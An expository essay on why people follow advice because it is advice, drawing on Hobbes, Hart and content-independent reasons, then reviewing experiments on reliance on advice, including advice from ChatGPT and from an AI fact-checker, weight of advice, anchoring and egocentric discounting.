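# Why people follow advice because it is advice, and what this means for trusting AI recommendations

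## What it means to follow advice because it is advice

Advice is a recommendation about what to choose or believe, which the recipient is free to reject. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and, more recently, computer scientists have studied how people respond to it. One hypothesis in this field is that people give a recommendation some weight simply because somebody made it, whatever the quality of the thing recommended. Anyone who defends this hypothesis has to explain why people also ignore a great deal of good advice.

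A driver's car keeps stalling. A mechanic recommends rebuilding the carburettor, and she pays for the job. If a friend asked why that was the right repair, she could answer only that the mechanic had recommended it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence for them, including why his own car kept stalling and the link between smoking and lung cancer, and said the list was practically endless. The driver's decision seems sensible, since mechanics know about carburettors and most drivers do not. But a driver who would have agreed to anything the mechanic proposed would have done the same, and much of the difficulty of the subject lies in telling these two drivers apart.

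The mechanic is the adviser, a role an AI system can also fill, and the driver is the advisee, who receives the recommendation and decides. The merit of the rebuild is how well it serves the driver's aims compared with alternatives such as a cheaper part or a different car. Deference means adopting the adviser's recommendation in place of one's own judgment, and people can follow advice without it. For example, if the mechanic shows the driver a cracked part and she concludes that the carburettor needs rebuilding, she has followed the advice on her own judgment.

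### Counsel, command and information

"Rebuild the carburettor" can be an order to an apprentice or a suggestion to a customer. In *Leviathan*, the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that writers confused commands with counsel because both can be phrased this way. He defined a command as an instruction that the speaker gives "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it". Someone giving counsel instead justifies it by its benefit to the hearer. Hobbes concluded that a soldier who has sworn obedience can be obliged to obey a commander, but nobody can be obliged to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring it falls on the person who ignores it. He added that promising to follow counsel turns it into a command.

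Hobbes's definition of counsel includes self-interested advice. It requires only that the speaker claim to seek the hearer's good, "whatsoever he intendeth", so a mechanic who recommends a needless rebuild to get more work is still giving counsel. Hobbes wrote that counsellors who rely on passion and oratory when they should be setting out consequences are "bribed by their own interest", even when their advice happens to be good. His first condition for a good counsellor is that the counsellor's interests do not conflict with those of the person counselled.

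More recent philosophers disagree about what an adviser is trying to achieve. *Philosophical Advice* (2021) analyses advice as a communicative act that characteristically aims to get the adviser's recommendation accepted, whether or not anyone asked for the advice or takes it up. In a doctoral thesis, Kim instead describes moral advising as an invitation to deliberate about reasons, and contrasts it with a demand for compliance. On the first account, someone who accepts moral advice without thinking has done what the adviser wanted, but on Kim's account they have declined the invitation to deliberate.

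Advice also differs from plain information and from observed action. A mechanic who only reports a cracked part leaves the driver to work out what to do about it. A driver who sees the mechanic rebuilding the carburettor on the mechanic's own car may infer that the mechanic thinks the job worth doing, although the mechanic has recommended nothing to anyone. Advice, information and observed action can all lead the driver to the same conclusion about the repair, which is why experimenters can compare advice with an action that reveals the same information. But they do not all call for the same suspicion. Hobbes observed that the natural objects from which people learn act on them "without passion or interest of their own", while counsellors often have ends to serve. A mechanic may have a reason to mislead a customer, but has little reason to mislead an onlooker while working on the mechanic's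 own car.

### Reasons that come from the source

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart built on Hobbes's chapter to explain how law has authority. Hart (1997), in *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad*, the Spanish translation of a 1982 essay, argues that the reasons a command is meant to supply are peremptory and content-independent. They are peremptory because the commander wants the hearer to act on the command instead of deliberating, not to weigh it as one more consideration. They are content-independent because a commander can order actions that have nothing in common and, in every case, intend the order itself to count as a reason. Someone who shuts a window because the room is cold, by contrast, has an ordinary reason, which depends on what shutting the window does.

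A content-independent reason is a reason to act that comes from the fact that something was said, not from what was said. In *The content-independence of political obligation*, Valentini (2018) likewise says that citizens are obliged to obey the law because it commands them to, whatever the "independent merits" of the actions it commands.

We can check for such a reason by changing the order and the speaker separately. In *In Defense of Content-Independence*, Adams imagines a parent who sends a child to bed and, when the child asks why, replies, "Because I told you to." If the parent instead says "Eat your peas," the child still has an equally strong reason to obey. If a stranger gives the same order, she no longer has that reason. Whether she has a reason to obey therefore depends on who is speaking, even though what she ought to do varies with the content of the order.

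Advice fits this scheme awkwardly. Adams notes that philosophers have used the opposite notion, content-dependence, to analyse it, and Hobbes's definition also suggests content-dependence because his counsellor argues from consequences. But Hart discusses a case very close to the mechanic's, in which people accept a scientific authority's word as a reason to believe something without going through the arguments. Within the authority's field, it does not matter which statement is at issue, and nobody has a duty to believe it. Hart adds that accepting the statement is reasonable only if the authority really has enough superior knowledge to make it more likely to be true than what other people would conclude from their own inquiries. He therefore distinguishes being an authority from being regarded as one, since people can regard someone as an authority by mistake.

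The phrase "content-independent" therefore covers two ideas, which Gur (2011) distinguishes in *Are Legal Rules Content-Independent Reasons?* In the weak sense, the reason to comply comes from some merit of the source, such as its being better placed to judge, rather than from the merit of the particular action. In the strong sense, the mere fact that the source has spoken is the reason. Many people find the strong sense baffling, because nobody can create a reason just by speaking. Gur answers that statements about reasons may be evaluative, concerning the reasons people really have, or descriptive, concerning the reasons people take themselves to have when they decide. The hypothesis about advice is descriptive, so it could be true that people treat a recommendation as a reason in itself even if it is not one. Whether deference to an authority is justified remains a separate question.

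### Two readings of the claim

"People follow advice because it is advice" can thus mean two things. On the evidence reading, the advisee treats the recommendation as evidence that the recommended action is worth taking. A car owner may reason, for example, that the mechanic is competent and probably honest, so the repair is probably worth having. This is content-independence in Gur's weak sense, and it can be rational. On the say-so reading, the advisee follows the recommendation whatever its merit, perhaps from habit or reluctance to offend the mechanic, and would still follow it if the signs of merit disappeared.

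Treating advice as evidence can justify following it in every disagreement, even if the adviser gives no reasons. Suppose there are two possible repairs, only one of which will work. The driver picks the right one 70% of the time, the mechanic 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, either the mechanic is right and the driver wrong (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24) or the reverse (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). The mechanic is right in 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%, of these cases, so the driver should always give way. With a mechanic who is right only 60% of the time, the figure is 0.18 / 0.46, or about 39%, and she should keep to her own choice. A driver who knew these figures and gave way equally often to both mechanics would be responding to something other than the merit of their advice.

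Experimenters can use this by lowering the quality of the advice and checking whether people follow it less. At the extreme, advice between two options that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so it should have no influence on people who treat advice only as evidence. The test works only if advisees know the quality of the advice or can detect it. Otherwise, they might keep following a bad adviser because they mistakenly believe the adviser is good, even though they care about quality.

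Another approach is to give two groups the same information but present it as advice to only one. If that group makes the recommended choice more often, the difference must come from the information having been given as advice. Even then, people may be treating the advice as evidence, because an advisee might reasonably suppose that people take more care over a choice when they recommend it to someone else.

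Removing the adviser's reasons tests whether people defer, but not whether deferring is sensible. If people follow a bare recommendation as often as one with an explanation, the explanation was not what persuaded them, and they were probably deferring. They may still have been right to defer, as the driver with the 80% mechanic was, even without an explanation.

The two readings are compatible. People might follow advice less as its quality falls, yet still follow it substantially when it is worthless. The interesting quantity would then be how much they follow worthless advice.

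### Measuring how far people follow

To measure this, researchers need to know what the advisee would have done without the advice. In the usual procedure, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system (the "judge" is the advisee), the participant gives a first estimate or makes a first choice, sees the advice, then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and found that 20 used this sequence. Four, some of them as part of larger projects, showed the advice alongside the task from the start, which makes it impossible to observe whether participants changed their minds.

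For numerical estimates the standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the advisee moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the driver first guesses that the repair will cost 100, a friend advises her to expect 160, and she settles on 120. The weight is (120 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 20 / 60, or 0.33, because she moved a third of the way to her friend's figure. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the friend, 0.5 that she split the difference, and 1 that she adopted the friend's figure. The weight can also fall below 0 if she moves away from the advice, or rise above 1 if she overshoots it.

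The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula then requires dividing by zero. A driver who guessed 160 may become much surer of that guess after hearing the same figure, but the formula can't measure this. The measure can also mislead when the two figures are close. With a first estimate of 100, advice of 102 and a final estimate of 105, the weight is 2.5, although the estimate barely changed. People may also revise a guess just because they see the question again, so a careful study needs a comparison group that revises without advice.

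Whether a weight of 0.33 is appropriate depends on how accurate the driver and her friend are. If they were equally accurate and made independent errors, she would do best on average to average the two estimates, and a weight of 0.33 would be egocentric discounting, which means giving advice less weight relative to one's own opinion than its accuracy justifies. If the friend knew nothing about cars, 0.33 would be too much. The same weight is also compatible with both readings of the claim, so researchers have to vary the quality or form of the advice as well as measure the response to it.

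When people choose between options, there is no distance to measure, so researchers classify outcomes by whether the advice is right or wrong and whether the advisee follows or rejects it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) adopt the labels below from earlier work.

| | Advisee follows | Advisee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental overriding |
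| Advice is wrong | Detrimental adherence | Corrective overriding |

Overreliance is following an AI system's advice when the advice is wrong (the bottom-left cell). Underreliance is rejecting the advice when it is right (the top-right cell). Appropriate reliance is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice (the other two cells). Advice counts as "right" here if it turned out to be right. Outside the laboratory, a recommendation can be sound on the evidence and still end badly, and it would be harsh to call everyone who followed it overreliant.

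Counting correct final answers can't replace this table, because advisees who use advice differently can get the same score. If an adviser is right in 75 of 100 choices between two options, an advisee who follows every recommendation gets 75 answers right without showing any ability to tell good advice from bad. Another advisee shows some of that ability by following 60 of the 75 right recommendations and rejecting 15 of the 25 wrong ones, but also gets 75 answers right.

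The advisee's initial answer also matters. According to Raees and Papangelis, ten of the 22 studies took what they call the traditional view and looked only at whether the final decision followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Under this view, an advisee who already had the right answer and then received advice that agreed with it is relying appropriately, although the advice may have changed nothing. Ten newer studies counted only informative disagreements, in which the advisee either started out wrong and switched to right advice or started out right and rejected wrong advice.

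In an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, 240 participants judged used-car prices with the help of an AI system that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments. The researchers made the advice right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement gave no information about whether the advice was right. Participants who could see that the assessments agreed still followed the advice more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so they were no better at telling good advice from bad. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change their decisions. These results could support the say-so reading, but agreement between two sources is usually some evidence that both are right, and participants may have applied that reasonable rule of thumb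 in an experiment designed so that it would not work.

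## Experiments that separate advice from the information in it

Experimenters have tried to separate the effect of being advised from the effect of the information in the advice by presenting the same information in another form, leaving out the adviser's reasons, or offering advice that contains no information.

### Advice compared with an equally informative action

Çelen, Kariv and Schotter (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning*, compared advice with an action that revealed the same information. Participants played a guessing game in groups of eight. At the start of each round, a computer drew a number between −10 and 10 for each player, with every value equally likely. The players took turns, in random order, choosing action A or B. A was correct if the eight numbers added up to zero or more, and otherwise B was. A correct action earned $2. Each group played 15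 rounds, and most versions of the game had 40 players.

Players did not see one another's numbers. In the action version, each player after the first saw whether the previous player had taken A or B before making a choice. In the advice version, they saw which action the previous player recommended, but not the action he or she had taken. In a combined version, they saw both.

Before seeing their own number, players each chose a cutoff between −10 and 10. The computer took action A if the player's number was above the cutoff and B if it was below. A cutoff of 0 meant relying entirely on one's own number. A cutoff of −5 meant leaning towards A, since only a number below −5 would produce B. The cutoff therefore measured how far the previous player's action or advice had swayed each player. After the computer showed the number and recorded the action, players in the advice and combined versions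 recommended A or B to the next player. They earned another $1 if that player acted correctly.

Suppose the first player takes A. A sensible first player has only his or her own number to go on and uses a cutoff of 0, so that number must lie between 0 and 10, with an average of 5. The second player should then choose A unless his or her own number is below −5, because only such a number would outweigh the expected 5. Each later player should lean further towards the previous action, since that action also reflects the ones before it. If the previous player's best cutoff is a distance c from zero, the next player's distance is 5 + c²/20, which gives 6.25 for the third player and 8.20 for the eighth.

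In theory, advice should have exactly the same effect as seeing the previous player's action. Advisers gain when the next player is right, so they should recommend what they did themselves, and players who expect this should treat "choose A" as they would treat learning that the previous player chose A. Çelen and colleagues show that the advice version has only two other equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which nobody can gain by being the only one to change. In one, everybody recommends the opposite of what they did and everybody knows it. In the other, advisers recommend at random and nobody listens. Advice is no more informative than actions in either case. In the experiment, about five in six recommendations matched the action the adviser had taken.

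Yet players leaned towards the previous player's advice in 74.1% of decisions, and towards the previous player's action in only 44.2%. They leaned the opposite way in 16.8% of decisions with advice and 39.2% of decisions with actions, and in the rest they set a cutoff of exactly 0. When players did agree with the previous player, they leaned about equally hard in both versions.

In the combined version, players leaned towards the advice 84.2% of the time when it matched the adviser's action. When the two conflicted, 60.2% of decisions sided with the advice and 24.1% with the action. Advisers set the cutoff that determined their action before seeing their number and gave advice afterwards, so this preference may reflect the adviser's extra information rather than a general trust in words over deeds. Advisers were most likely to contradict their own action when they had set an extreme cutoff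 and their number then fell close to it. For example, a player who had set a cutoff of −8 and then drew −7 would have taken A automatically, but might have had second thoughts on seeing such a low number. Siding with the advice in that case is sensible because it is the adviser's latest opinion.

Following advice also helped players. They acted correctly 72.0% of the time in the advice version and 76.8% in the combined version, compared with 62.5% in the action version and the 50% expected from guessing. The advisers had an interest in being helpful, so these figures don't show how players would have done with advisers who gained from their mistakes. The best strategy was always to lean towards the previous player, and even the advised players did this too little, so the experiment provides no example of excessive deference. The puzzle is why people neglected useful information more when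 it came as an action than when it came as advice.

One possible explanation is timing. In this game, players chose a cutoff before seeing their number, and the cutoff then determined their action, whereas advisers saw their number before giving advice. Players might therefore have thought advice was better informed, even though in equilibrium it was not. To check, Çelen and colleagues ran a control version without advice or cutoffs. Players saw their own number and the previous player's action before choosing A or B, so each action came from someone who had already seen their number. When a player's own number favored the other choice, the player copied the previous action 46.5% of the time. This was close to the 44.2% for actions in the original game and well below the 74.1% for advice, so the researchers concluded that timing was not the explanation.

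But these percentages don't measure the same behaviour. The 46.5% covers only cases in which the player's own number disagreed with the previous action. The 74.1% and 44.2% cover all decisions after the first, which players made before they knew their number, and they count even a slight lean as following. A player using the best strategy would score 100% on the measure of leaning, but would copy the previous action when their own number disagreed with it only about 71% of the time, averaged over the second to eighth turns, because a strongly contrary number should outweigh that action.

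We can put the versions on roughly the same scale. Players who agreed with the previous player set cutoffs close to the theoretical ones, so about 71% of the disagreeing numbers they drew would not have been enough to change their action. On that assumption, players followed advice against their own number in about 53% of cases (0.741 × 0.71) and followed an action in about 31% (0.442 × 0.71). The control version's 46.5% is much closer to the figure for advice. This rough comparison suggests that timing could account for a good part of the gap between advice and actions.

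The accuracy figures are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. Control players acted correctly 63.2% of the time, barely more often than players in the original action version and clearly less often than the advised players. But accuracy is only an indirect measure of following, because it also depends on how players use their own numbers.

The versions differed in other ways. Only advisers could earn the extra $1, so advisees knew that the previous player had a stake in their success. The data for the action version came from an experiment that Çelen and Kariv had published in 2005, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to see advice or actions. Çelen and colleagues suggest that players may have listened to advisers because advisers think carefully before speaking. The experiment is good evidence that people respond differently to advice and to actions, but it can't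 show that they follow advice regardless of merit.

### Moral advice with and without an argument

Another way to look for deference is to remove the adviser's reasons and see whether people follow the advice any less. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) did this with the footbridge dilemma, a standard problem in moral philosophy. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Pushing a stranger off a bridge into its path would save them but kill him. Participants had to say whether pushing him was the right thing to do.

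Before answering, participants read a short exchange in which somebody asked whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, and an adviser replied. The researchers varied three features of the reply. It advised either for or against the sacrifice. It gave the recommendation, in the same words, either alone or with several sentences of argument. The researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT, described as an AI-powered chatbot, or to a "moral advisor". ChatGPT had written all the replies, so any difference between the two advisers had to come from the label. The experiment ran online in May 2023, and the analysis covers the 1,269 people who could afterwards identify both who had advised them and what the advice was.

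The table gives the percentage of participants in each group who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Adviser | Argument included? | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |

The direction of the advice had a very large effect, but the argument had no detectable effect. If the arguments had persuaded people, the groups that read them should have moved further apart. Those groups were instead slightly closer together, although chance could easily explain that.

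The lack of a detectable difference doesn't rule out a small one. With around 170 people in each group advised to push, the difference between two of these percentages has a margin of error of about nine points, so an argument from the moral advisor could have raised approval by six points or so without contradicting the data. That would still be small compared with the nearly 60-point difference between opposite recommendations.

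Participants had noticed the arguments, since they rated advice as more plausible when it came with one. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated ChatGPT's advice 3.95 with an argument and 3.29 without, and the moral advisor's 3.76 and 3.12. They also rated the moral advisor as more authoritative than ChatGPT, by 2.91 to 2.28. Yet they followed the advice to much the same extent whoever gave it and whether or not it included an argument.

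Among participants who followed the advice, those who believed it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than those who believed it came from a moral advisor. The ratings were 4.31 and 3.79 when the advice included an argument, and 3.49 and 3.13 when it didn't. Since the wording was identical, Krügel and colleagues suspect that people followed the advice first and justified doing so afterwards, rating the chatbot's advice as more plausible because they couldn't appeal to the chatbot's authority. However, the comparison includes only people who followed the advice, and those who follow a chatbot may differ from those who follow a moral advisor.

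People advised to push the stranger gave very different answers from people advised not to. But the experiment had no group that answered without advice, so we don't know how far each recommendation moved people from what they would have said anyway. Earlier surveys found that most people think it wrong to push the stranger. If these participants were similar, the advice to push probably had the larger effect. Excluding people who misremembered the adviser or the advice may also have made the advice look more influential, because people who didn't take in a recommendation were unlikely to be influenced by it.

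The footbridge case is in some ways an easy place for advice without an argument to succeed, because participants could supply the argument themselves. The description of the problem already contains the main argument for pushing, that five deaths are worse than one, and the main objection is obvious to anyone who imagines pushing the stranger. Participants also had nothing to lose by agreeing, since the dilemma was hypothetical and they received $1.25 whatever they answered. We can't infer from a single dilemma whether people would follow advice as readily about a moral choice in their own lives. The dilemma also has no agreed answer, so it is hard to say that anyone who followed the advice made a mistake.

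The chatbot text was also old. The researchers took it from a study that had collected ChatGPT's answers in December 2022, soon after its release. They note that ChatGPT later began to recognise the dilemma and stopped taking sides. The age of the text matters little for whether people need reasons before they follow a recommendation, but it makes the percentages a poor guide to how today's chatbots influence moral opinion.

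### Verdicts on health claims

Removing the reasons may have different effects when a question has a factual answer. Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, asked 300 people in the United States to rate ten statements about health from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). After rating each statement, participants saw the verdict of what the researchers presented as an AI fact-checker, then rated the statement again. Half the verdicts were wrong.

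One group saw only a sentence reporting that, based on data the system had collected, the statement was likely true, or that it was likely false. A second group also saw a poor explanation, which might be vague, support the opposite conclusion, or discuss cats when the statement was about people. A third group saw a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to argue for both answers so that they could show whichever one they needed.

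Between 43% and 67% of participants who saw a bare verdict moved towards it, depending on the statement. The average across the ten statements was about 58%, compared with about 60% when the verdict came with a poor explanation and 69% when it came with a plausible one. But many people moved only a little. Between 12% and 35% of those who saw a bare verdict changed sides, for example from believing a statement to disbelieving it. The average shift was between about 1.6 and 3.7 points on a scale spanning 20 points.

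Bad reasons were about as effective as no reasons, although many participants complained about them. Good reasons helped somewhat, and the difference was statistically significant for five of the ten statements. Reasons mattered more here than in the footbridge experiment, perhaps because an explanation of a health claim can tell people something they didn't know, whereas an argument about the trolley mostly repeats considerations they have already thought of. The experiments also measured different things, since participants could move slightly towards a verdict about health but had to either approve or disapprove of pushing the stranger.

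When verdicts came without an explanation, an average of about 55% of participants moved towards the wrong ones and 60% towards the right ones. The right and wrong verdicts concerned different statements, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little sign that people could tell which verdicts were right. Before seeing any verdict, a majority in each group had judged three of the five relevant statements correctly. Wrong verdicts overturned all three majorities when they came with plausible explanations, but none when they came without.

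These results do not clearly favour the say-so reading, on which people follow advice whatever its merit, because participants did not know that the fact-checker was right only half the time. Sergeeva and colleagues had introduced it as an assistant for detecting health misinformation, and participants had no obvious reason to expect it to do no better than chance. Someone with only a vague opinion about a medical claim could reasonably move a few points towards such a system's verdict. Participants also had little incentive to be accurate, and the study had no comparison group that rated the statements twice without seeing a verdict.

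### Numbers that people know to be arbitrary

Numerical advice can also affect people through anchoring, which is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have seen, even if it has nothing to do with the question. The driver who raised her estimate of the repair bill when a friend told her to expect 160 might also have raised it a little if she had seen the number 160 on a bus. If so, the weight she gave to her friend's advice includes a reaction to the number itself.

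In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler (2019) ran four experiments that presented the same numbers either as advice or as arbitrary anchors. Participants gave the anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still moved their final judgments. How much participants used a number was related to how confident they felt when it was presented as advice, but not when it was presented as an anchor. This suggests that they did not regard the anchors as informative, even though their judgments moved towards them.

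The extra weight that people gave to advice is the closest these experiments come to showing an effect of being advised. Suppose, using invented figures, that the driver would move a third of the way towards her friend's 160 and a tenth of the way towards the same number on a bus. Only the difference between a third and a tenth comes from the number being advice. Even that difference may be entirely rational, since a friend's opinion about a repair is evidence about its cost and a number on a bus is not. Hütter and Fiedler found that it mattered whether the number was about the item participants were judging, but not whether its source was described as a person or a computer. People who simply deferred to anyone offering advice would presumably care less about whether the advice was relevant.

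In the four experiments of *On the Inability to Ignore Useless Advice* (2017), Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt described the advice to participants as useless, but participants still adjusted their estimates towards it. The adjustment remained after the researchers accounted for any intention to use the advice. They attribute it to anchoring, and they found that this part of the response did not depend on how good the advice was.

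If people give weight to advice they know is useless, that is poor evidence that they defer to the adviser, unless they are also shown to give it more weight than a number nobody has recommended. The say-so reading predicts that people will follow such advice, but Hütter and Fiedler's arbitrary anchors had a similar effect without anyone recommending them. Anchoring may matter a great deal in practice, for instance when a salesman opens with a high price, but the salesman could get some of the same effect by displaying the number without recommending it.

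### Paying for predictions of coin flips

Almost anyone can understand that a prediction of a fair coin flip is worthless. In *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014) offered such predictions for sale to 378 university students in Thailand and Singapore. The students bet on five coin flips, and a correct bet paid double the stake. It would have been difficult to suspect a trick, because the students supplied the coins, a different volunteer flipped each time, and the researchers changed the coin after the second and fourth flips.

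Every student had five sealed envelopes, each containing a prediction for one round. A student could pay 10 tokens to open the envelope before betting, or open it for free after the flip to see whether the prediction had been right. The researchers gave no hint of who or what had produced the predictions. They had arranged for about half the predictions to be right in each round, so that by luck some students would see only correct ones. After one round, 191 students had seen a correct prediction, and after four rounds, 23 had seen four correct predictions in a row.

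The experiment is informative because students had to pay to see a prediction in advance. Heads and tails are equally likely, so someone who follows the prediction does no worse on average than someone who picks at random. But paying to see it only loses money, so a student who understood this should never have bought one.

In the first round, 55 students, or 14.5%, bought a prediction. Powdthavee and Riyanto could not tell whether these students had misunderstood the instructions or really thought that coin flips were predictable, so they concentrated on the other 323. Among these students, buying depended heavily on how accurate the earlier predictions had been. About 9% of those whose first prediction had been correct bought the second. In the fifth and last round, 43% of those who had seen four correct predictions bought one. Only 1% to 4% of students who had seen both right and wrong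 predictions bought one in a given round. In each round, between 72% and 89% of buyers bet as the prediction recommended.

The 43% is based on only 23 students, the ones who had seen four correct predictions. But the rise was steady from round to round, and it remained when the researchers controlled for other differences between students. Students who did better on a test of probability were no less swayed by a run of correct predictions.

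This is clearly irrational, but the students behaved as if they were looking for signs of merit and mistook luck for skill. If they had valued predictions simply because somebody offered them, far more than 14.5% should have bought one at the start, and a mixed record shouldn't have put them off. About 17% of the students who saw four wrong predictions bought the fifth, apparently to bet against it, so they too thought that the envelopes contained information.

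Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024), in *When Transparency Fails*, later tested whether people would stop buying predictions if they knew how the predictions came about. They repeated the experiment with 750 students in Singapore and showed some of them a diagram of how the researchers had randomly divided the predictions among the envelopes. These students were significantly less willing to pay after a run of correct predictions, and much of the demand disappeared. This again suggests that people had been treating the correct predictions as evidence of merit.

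For other students, the 10 tokens went to a charity, CARE International, instead of to the experimenters. The explanation worked less well for these students, who were more inclined to donate for a prediction after a run of successes even though they knew the run was luck. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that people may have hoped to keep their luck going by doing something good. The students may also have liked the idea of giving to charity, in which case they were not paying only for the prediction.

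However, a person who refuses to pay for a prediction might still act on one that a friend offers for free, particularly if ignoring it would be awkward. The experiment couldn't test this because its predictions came in envelopes rather than from an adviser. It measured how people value a forecast from nobody in particular, but a good deal of ordinary advice comes from someone who is present and waiting for an answer.

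### What the designs isolate

Each of these experiments removes a different explanation for why people follow advice, so they are easier to interpret side by side.

| Experiment | What varied | What this isolates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Çelen and colleagues | Whether players saw the previous player's action or advice | The form of the message, with equal information in theory | Whether players thought that advisers had taken more care or knew more |
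| Krügel and colleagues | Whether moral advice included an argument | The effect of the adviser's stated reasons | What people would have judged without advice |
| Sergeeva and colleagues | Whether a verdict had no explanation, a poor one or a plausible one | The effect of an explanation on a factual judgment | How accurate people believed the system to be |
| Hütter and Fiedler | Whether the same number was advice or an arbitrary anchor | The weight that advice receives beyond the pull of a number | Whether the extra weight exceeds what the advice deserves |
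| Powdthavee and Riyanto | How many worthless predictions had come true by luck | The effect of an apparent record of success | Whether people would follow worthless advice that is free and comes from a person |

A stricter test of the say-so reading would combine several of these features. In one group, an identifiable person would recommend one of two options, and participants would know that the recommendation came from a coin toss. A second group would see a coin toss pick the same option, but nobody would recommend it. If the first group chose that option more often, neither the information in the advice nor the mere mention of the option could explain the difference.

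## When people discount or ignore advice

In experiments with numerical estimates, people usually give less than full weight to advice that is as good as their own judgment. Someone with a general disposition to follow advice would give it at least full weight. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, built their account of advice-taking around this tendency to underweight advice, known as egocentric discounting. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, used people's final judgments to calculate how heavily they had weighted their initial opinions and the advice, and found that they favoured their own opinions.

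Many similar experiments followed. In a 2006 review, Bonaccio and Dalal sorted the possible influences on advisees, such as their confidence, what they know about the adviser and whether they are paid for accuracy. They also called for meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, once there were enough. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 39% of the way from their first estimate to the advice. The analysis found no sign that age, gender or living in an individualistic culture affected how far people moved, although few of the studies included children or older people.

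The true average may be lower than 39%. The spread of results suggests that some studies that found low weights were never published. Researchers also tend to record a move away from the advice as zero instead of a negative number, which pushes the average up.

### Why averaging usually does better

When the adviser is as accurate as the person being advised, it is hard to do better than giving the advice a weight of 0.5. Suppose the driver's repair will cost 140. She and her friend are each equally likely to guess 30 too high or 30 too low, and their errors are independent. Half the time, they both guess 110 or both guess 170, and combining the guesses doesn't help. The other half of the time, one guesses 110 and the other 170. Averaging then gives 140, while moving a third of the way toward her friend's guess leaves the driver off by 10. On average, she is off by 30 if she ignores her friend,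 by 20 if she moves a third of the way and by 15 if she averages.

Averaging doesn't always give the closest estimate. If the repair cost 115, and the driver guessed 100 and her adviser 160, moving a third of the way toward the adviser's guess would give 120, which is closer than the average of 130. But the driver can't know beforehand when her own guess will be closer.

A mild discount also loses fairly little accuracy when the two people are equally accurate. Moving a third of the way toward the friend's estimate gives the driver 89% of the benefit of averaging, as measured by squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily. The loss becomes large when the friend is a much better judge.

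*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two common explanations for why people discount advice. One is that they anchor on their own first estimate and adjust it too little. The other is that they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. The driver, for example, remembers what her last repair cost but doesn't know why her friend said 160. Both explanations suggest that people would discount advice less if they received it before forming an opinion.

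### Keeping one's own lower score

In most of these experiments, advisees don't know exactly how good the advice is, so they may discount it because they doubt it. In *Ignoring Good Advice*, Ronayne and Sgroi (2018) removed that doubt. They asked 1,503 people online to guess ten coin tosses and solve ten visual puzzles from an IQ test. Participants then learned their own scores and those of two earlier participants, one who had guessed seven tosses correctly and one who had solved nine puzzles. For each task, they could submit their own answers or the earlier participant's. The researchers would pick ten people at random, check one submitted answer from each and pay a bonus if it was correct. A participant with four correct guesses could therefore raise the chance that a checked guess was right from 40% to 70% by submitting the earlier participant's guesses.

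Participants kept their own answers in about 25% of cases where switching would have improved their chances. When their own score was higher than the earlier participant's, they switched in only 2 of 73 cases. This suggests that people don't generally adopt whatever an adviser offers.

When the gain was the same, people were more reluctant to accept help from someone whose advantage came from skill. Among the 143 participants who stood to gain equally on both tasks, 12 took the better coin guesses but refused the better puzzle answers, and nobody did the reverse. Participants as a whole refused the better coin guesses more often than the better puzzle answers (28% versus 21%), but switching usually offered a bigger gain on the puzzles.

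Some participants read that the earlier participants had received $100 for doing well, instead of 50 cents. They switched to better answers about 5.5 percentage points less often, although the payment did not affect how good the answers were.

The stakes were tiny, because with ten winners among 1,503 people and a bonus of 50 cents, raising one's chance on a task from 40% to 70% was worth less than a tenth of a cent. Ronayne and Sgroi argue that random mistakes can't explain the results, because people would then have accepted worse answers about as often as they refused better ones. But people who didn't bother to compare the scores might have kept their own answers, which would produce both the many refusals of better answers and the near absence of switches to worse ones.

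The researchers also avoided the words "advice" and "adviser", and nobody recommended that participants switch. The experiment shows that people pass up better answers from others, but not whether a recommendation would have made them more willing to switch.

### Paying more for data than for advice

In the coin-flip experiments, some people paid for worthless predictions after seeing several come true. By contrast, *On the informational content of advice* (Nyarko, Schotter and Sopher, 2005) found that people offered too little for useful advice. Participants chose between a safe $5 and an investment that paid $10 or nothing, with an unknown chance of success. Before choosing, they could bid for help from people who had already played many rounds with the same chance of success. They could bid for the results those players had seen, their estimates of the chance of success, or only a recommendation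 to invest or play safe.

The results and the recommendation should be worth the same, because a sensible adviser recommends investing if more than half of the rounds were profitable, and a buyer who saw the results would use the same rule. Each was worth about $1.20, but participants bid an average of $1.56 for the results and $0.77 for the recommendation.

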